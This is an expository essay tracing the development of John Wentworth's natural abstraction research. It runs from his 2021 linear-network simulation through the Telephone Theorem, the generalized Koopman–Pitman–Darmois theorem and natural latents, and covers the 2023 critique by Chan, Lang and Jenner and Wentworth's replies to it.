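Wentworth expected the method to work directly on some physical systems with little noise and with friction in most of their moving parts, so that small disturbances die out. He saw a much narrower use in machine learning. A model would have to be close to linear, preferably with variables that follow bell curves, and be large and deep enough to keep most neighborhoods far apart. He thought the method could be a powerful way to see what is going on inside such a model, but he had no example of one.

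Living things and machines raise a further difficulty because they are not random. A commenter pointed out that they often adjust many parts at once to hold some quantity steady. For instance, a thermostat keeps a room near 20 °C. The temperature then hardly varies, so it has little covariance with anything, even though the heating system is organized around it. The commenter suggested imitating this in the simulation by tuning the weights of many variables to keep other variables, further along the arrows, close to zero. Random weights would rarely do this.

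A commenter in the same discussion thought PCA might work better on natural systems than on designed ones, because it relies on the same information appearing in several places, and designers often keep noise low and remove redundancy. The commenter thought SVD between distant regions might work equally well on both.

Wentworth replied that he expected optimization to favor particular abstractions. If an optimizer's objective depends on some quantity, the optimizer will arrange the system so that information about that quantity is available wherever it is needed. We can also treat the whole optimization process as the system. Variables throughout that system are adjusted to serve the objective, so information about the objective is available in many places, and the objective itself is probably a natural abstraction. He added that he had not yet worked out all the math.

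## Why linear approximation was abandoned, and what replaced it

### The trouble with chaos

By September 2021, Wentworth had given up on extending the simulation. He had planned to move from linear systems to mildly chaotic ones by treating each small part of a chaotic system as roughly linear. In his update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that month, he called this approach a "nonstarter".

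Chaos magnifies small uncertainties until they wipe out most long-term information, as in the gas. Wentworth thought that many everyday abstractions consist of the information that chaos leaves intact, so his method had to handle chaos. He had hoped to use local linear models to calculate something like a Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate, and to work out from it which information disappears.

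Two simple rules show why the rate isn't enough. Both start with a number between 0 and 1 and double it at every step. The first rule keeps the whole result, so 0.7 becomes 1.4. The second drops anything before the decimal point, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. Under both rules, the gap between two very close numbers almost always doubles, so the rules have the same local linear models. But doubling a binary number moves all its digits one place to the left, and the second rule deletes the digit that crosses the point, so after 30 steps it has deleted the first 30 binary digits of the starting number. Under the first rule, halving the result 30 times recovers the starting number.

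The second rule destroys information because it keeps sending numbers back into the range they came from. In Wentworth's similar description of chaotic systems, a trajectory leaves a small region, makes a large loop and eventually returns extremely close to where it began. A linear model of the small region shows how fast trajectories separate inside it, but doesn't cover the loop outside, which determines what information is lost.

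David Reber, a commenter on the update, thought Wentworth had given up too much. Reber argued that chaos requires feedback, which the simulated network lacked because its arrows never formed a loop. Reber added that many useful systems aren't chaotic, so there should be useful steps between a linear network without feedback and full chaos, such as a linear network with feedback.

Wentworth replied that he had worked on chaos before finding a more general result, the Telephone Theorem, which covers chaotic systems along with many others. Such systems can be drawn as networks without loops even when they have feedback. Each variable gets a separate copy for every moment, the arrows run forward in time, and the same rules repeat at each step. He didn't respond to the suggestion about intermediate cases. The linear method could still suit a solid object with plenty of friction, and the argument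 about chaos gives no reason to avoid using it there.

### The Telephone Theorem

The Telephone Theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Wentworth imagined a series of nested Markov blankets around a region. Information from the region must pass through each blanket in turn to reach distant variables.

Call the state of the region M₀ and the states of the blankets M₁, M₂ and so on. No blanket can contain information about M₀ that the previous blanket lacked, so the mutual information can only fall or stay the same:

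I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

A finite quantity that never rises and can't go below zero must approach a limit. Close to the limit, each step loses almost nothing. If a step loses nothing at all, the two blankets imply the same probabilities for the original state:

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁).

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint, because something computed from one blanket always equals something computed from the next. In the gas, the blankets can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments, and the total energy is the same in each. The information can also change form between blankets. Air some distance from a toaster is cooler than the toaster, but if the difference is predictable, an observer can correct for it and no information is lost.

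Wentworth had already worked out that only deterministic constraints conserve information perfectly, but he dropped the idea because it seemed useless for noisy systems. About two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested blankets, he realized that the information must level off, which makes the same condition relevant to noisy systems too. He was excited mainly because finding constraints means solving equations, which is often hard but much easier than computing integrals over thousands of noise variables.

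A noisy system can also keep information without any exact constraint. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth imagines cutting two new pieces of string to match an old one, throwing the old one away, and repeating this with each new piece. Every cut adds a small independent error. The table compares this with repeatedly copying a single string. It shows how many bits of information about the original length remain, assuming the original length and each error have variance 1.

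| Rounds of copying | One copy of each string | Two copies of each string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

In the single line, ten rounds add errors with a total variance of 10, and the information eventually falls to zero. With two copies, the number of strings doubles each round, so the errors increasingly cancel out in the average length. They add a variance of 1/2 to the average in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, for a total of 1 in the limit. The average therefore keeps half a bit of information about the original length forever. By the tenth round, the average typically changes by about 0.03 per round. This change shrinks toward zero, but successive averages are almost never exactly equal.

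Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit involves averaging of this kind, but amplification is a counterexample. If each variable in a line is twice the previous one plus noise with variance 1, dividing the nth variable by 2ⁿ gives the original value plus an error whose variance approaches 1/3. One bit therefore survives at any distance, even though each step has only one variable and so nothing to average over. The 2021 network may contain constraints like this, since its weights make the average variance roughly double with each step.

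The theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner gave its first full formal proof in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of Wentworth's project. In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they point out that the theorem also applies to a chain that passes on everything perfectly, where the summary is as large as the original message. So the theorem can't explain why Wentworth's simulation needed only about three numbers.

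### Constant summaries and exponential families

Wentworth also followed up his guess under *Computing Natural Abstractions* that a generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem might explain the constant size of the summary.

The original theorem, from the 1930s, is about estimating an unknown quantity from repeated measurements. If the measurements follow a bell curve with an unknown mean and variance, a statistician needs only their number, their sum and the sum of their squares, however many measurements there are. For some other distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails, estimating the center without losing information generally requires the whole list of measurements.

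As *KPD is a weak obstruction* explains, a summary of fixed size is possible only for exponential families, provided that the measurements are independent, follow the same distribution and meet some technical conditions. The probabilities in an exponential family have the form

P(x | θ) = h(x) exp(g(θ) · T(x)) / Z(θ),

where θ is the unknown quantity, T(x) is a short list of features of the measurement and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of many independent measurements adds up their features, so the totals are all anyone needs to keep. Physicists use the same form for a gas at a steady temperature, with energy as the feature.

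Variables in a physical system are rarely independent, so Wentworth spent about two months extending the theorem to networks, in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021). In the extended version, if a small summary captures all the information in a sparsely connected network about some unknown quantity, then the network has the exponential form, apart from a limited number of exceptions. He hoped that the features would be the deterministic constraints of the Telephone Theorem. A program could then store an abstraction as a few functions instead of an enormous table of probabilities. In September 2021, he thought he was very close to a program that could take a simulation and output its abstractions.

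Chan and colleagues confirmed the extended theorem, apart from some technical conditions. But Wentworth told them that his proof linking it to abstractions was wrong and that he thought there was an 80% chance that the claim itself was false. Even if the claim were true, the theorem wouldn't have explained why the summary in the simulation was small. The theorem assumes a small summary and derives the exponential form of the probabilities, which the simulated network already had because all its variables followed bell curves.

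### From distance to redundancy

The Telephone Theorem can give a different summary for each series of blankets. In 2022, Wentworth proposed a definition that didn't depend on the choice of blankets. Information that travels far has to be present in many places along the way, so one can look for redundancy instead of distance. For example, any small patch of a spinning gear is enough to estimate how fast the whole gear is turning, but distant patches don't help to estimate the exact velocity of one atom.

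Wentworth tested for redundancy by erasing one variable, drawing a new value for it at random based on all the others, and repeating this many times with different variables. The gear's speed survives because it can be recovered from the remaining patches each time, but the velocities of individual atoms are soon scrambled. Information also disappears if the copies are imperfect. For example, if the system is a coin toss and a written record that is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and after 100 redraws almost no information about the original toss remains.

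Wentworth argued that the information left at the end of this process contains the Telephone summaries for every possible series of blankets. But the mathematics was incomplete. A finite system in which every combination of values is possible eventually loses all information about its starting state, so the definition needs an infinite system or a careful choice of when to stop. Wentworth also told Chan and colleagues that one of the theorems in this work had a faulty proof and might be false.

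Later in 2022, Wentworth tried defining an abstraction as the smallest variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another. Natural latents combine this idea with redundancy.

### Natural latents and translation between minds

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the temperature of a gas in a model of its molecules. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

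- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas. An observer can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk and, once they know it, can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

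The paper's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

A natural latent is enough because Alice's latent can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it is information the two parts share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine hers. For the converse, suppose Alice's latent must be a function of whichever latent Bob chooses. Bob could choose X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, so her latent must be a function of X₁. He could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

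The theorem still works when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

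This is much closer to the convergence claim than anything in the 2021 simulation, but the guarantee has strong conditions. The agents have to divide the world into the same two parts and agree on their predictions. A function from Bob's latent to Alice's may also be too difficult to compute in practice. Chan and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 with the example of a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse, so that nobody can read the coded message even though it contains all the information in the original. Wentworth agreed and said that how to represent abstractions had become his main focus.

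### What natural latents imply for the simulated network

For jointly Gaussian variables, canonical correlations determine whether an exact natural latent exists. The redundancy condition requires some function of X₁ to always equal some function of X₂, so their correlation is 1 unless both are constant. By a standard result, no function of X₁, even a nonlinear one, can have a correlation with a function of X₂ above the largest canonical correlation. Two regions can therefore have a nontrivial exact natural latent only if at least one canonical correlation equals 1. Mediation also requires all the others to be 0 or 1, because any value in between would leave dependence that the latent doesn't explain.

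Two separate neighborhoods in Wentworth's network can never meet this condition, because every variable has its own noise and no weighted sum in one neighborhood exactly matches a weighted sum in another. So his three summary quantities could be approximately natural at best.

However, approximate natural latents are easy to find in linear systems. Suppose each of two regions contains 100 independent noisy measurements of the same length, where the length and the noise in each measurement have variance 1. Averaging the measurements within each region gives two estimates with a correlation of about 0.99, and the measurements in the two regions are independent once the length is known. We would need the canonical correlations between Wentworth's neighborhoods to tell whether his summary quantities come close to this.

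### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's replies

Chan and colleagues agreed that abstraction was worth studying, but thought the theory supported much less than many readers assumed. One problem was that the theorems applied at infinite distance, while most useful abstractions work over limited distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed completely. He said he had kept his proofs informal partly because he didn't yet know the best way to handle finite distances, and later admitted that this was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorem makes some progress on this problem because it applies to finite systems and allows for errors.

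They also objected that the results depend on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose the positions of two particles are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The positions share about 1.2 bits of information. A physicist could equally well describe the same particles by their center of mass and the distance between them, which share no information.

Wentworth answered that physical interactions are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into patches, and that how one describes the inside of each patch shouldn't matter. Canonical correlations support the latter claim because they stay the same under any reversible linear change of variables within a patch. One critic was still doubtful, since physicists often describe large groups of particles by their center of mass, and many small local changes of description can add up to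 one that mixes distant patches.

Wentworth conceded more on the size of summaries. In 2022, he had written that the abstractability claim was "basically proven", but none of his theorems showed that the summaries were small. He acknowledged that he had been overexcited. His experience with physics had led him to assume that deterministic constraints would be few, which he now thought was arguably false in general.

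Chan and colleagues also worried that nearly two years had passed without a major empirical test, although Wentworth had said three times in 2021 that he expected to run experiments soon. He replied that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answers quickly, not to produce impressive evidence for others. He had done some simple checks on neural networks that recognize handwritten digits. According to *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, he and a colleague had also tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A similar attempt on a network that generates images worked "quite well", but he had published neither result. Without the details, other researchers can't judge how much these experiments support the hypothesis.

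### The project since 2025

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents, but these are no longer their main focus. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold and says they are now looking for the next one. Natural latents can help identify which variables belong in a high-level law, such as pressure and temperature in the gas law, but they provide little information about the law itself or the best way to represent the variables. There is also no general method for generating realistic low-level details from a summary.

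Wentworth now distinguishes two approaches to the problem. One is to study physical systems to find out which abstractions suit them, which was the purpose of the 2021 simulation. The other is to study how trained neural networks represent patterns in the world. He considers the second approach much less developed.

Some readers doubt that the project is close to a general theory. One commenter on the 2025 update thought that concepts like love and humor depend on the structure of human minds and might not be natural for an AI system. Another thought that natural latents explain a few very simple cases, but that human concepts involve far too many mechanisms for any single formula. One of the 2023 critique's authors later commented that people seemed to discuss natural abstractions much less than before. Possible reasons were that Wentworth was writing less about them, that he had stopped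 mentoring junior researchers in a training program, and that other areas of AI safety had attracted more interest.

Chan and colleagues left the linear approach out of their review because Wentworth had already dropped it, and the 2025 update doesn't mention it. But the 2026 post *Gaussian Natural Latents* contains new mathematical work on the Gaussian case.
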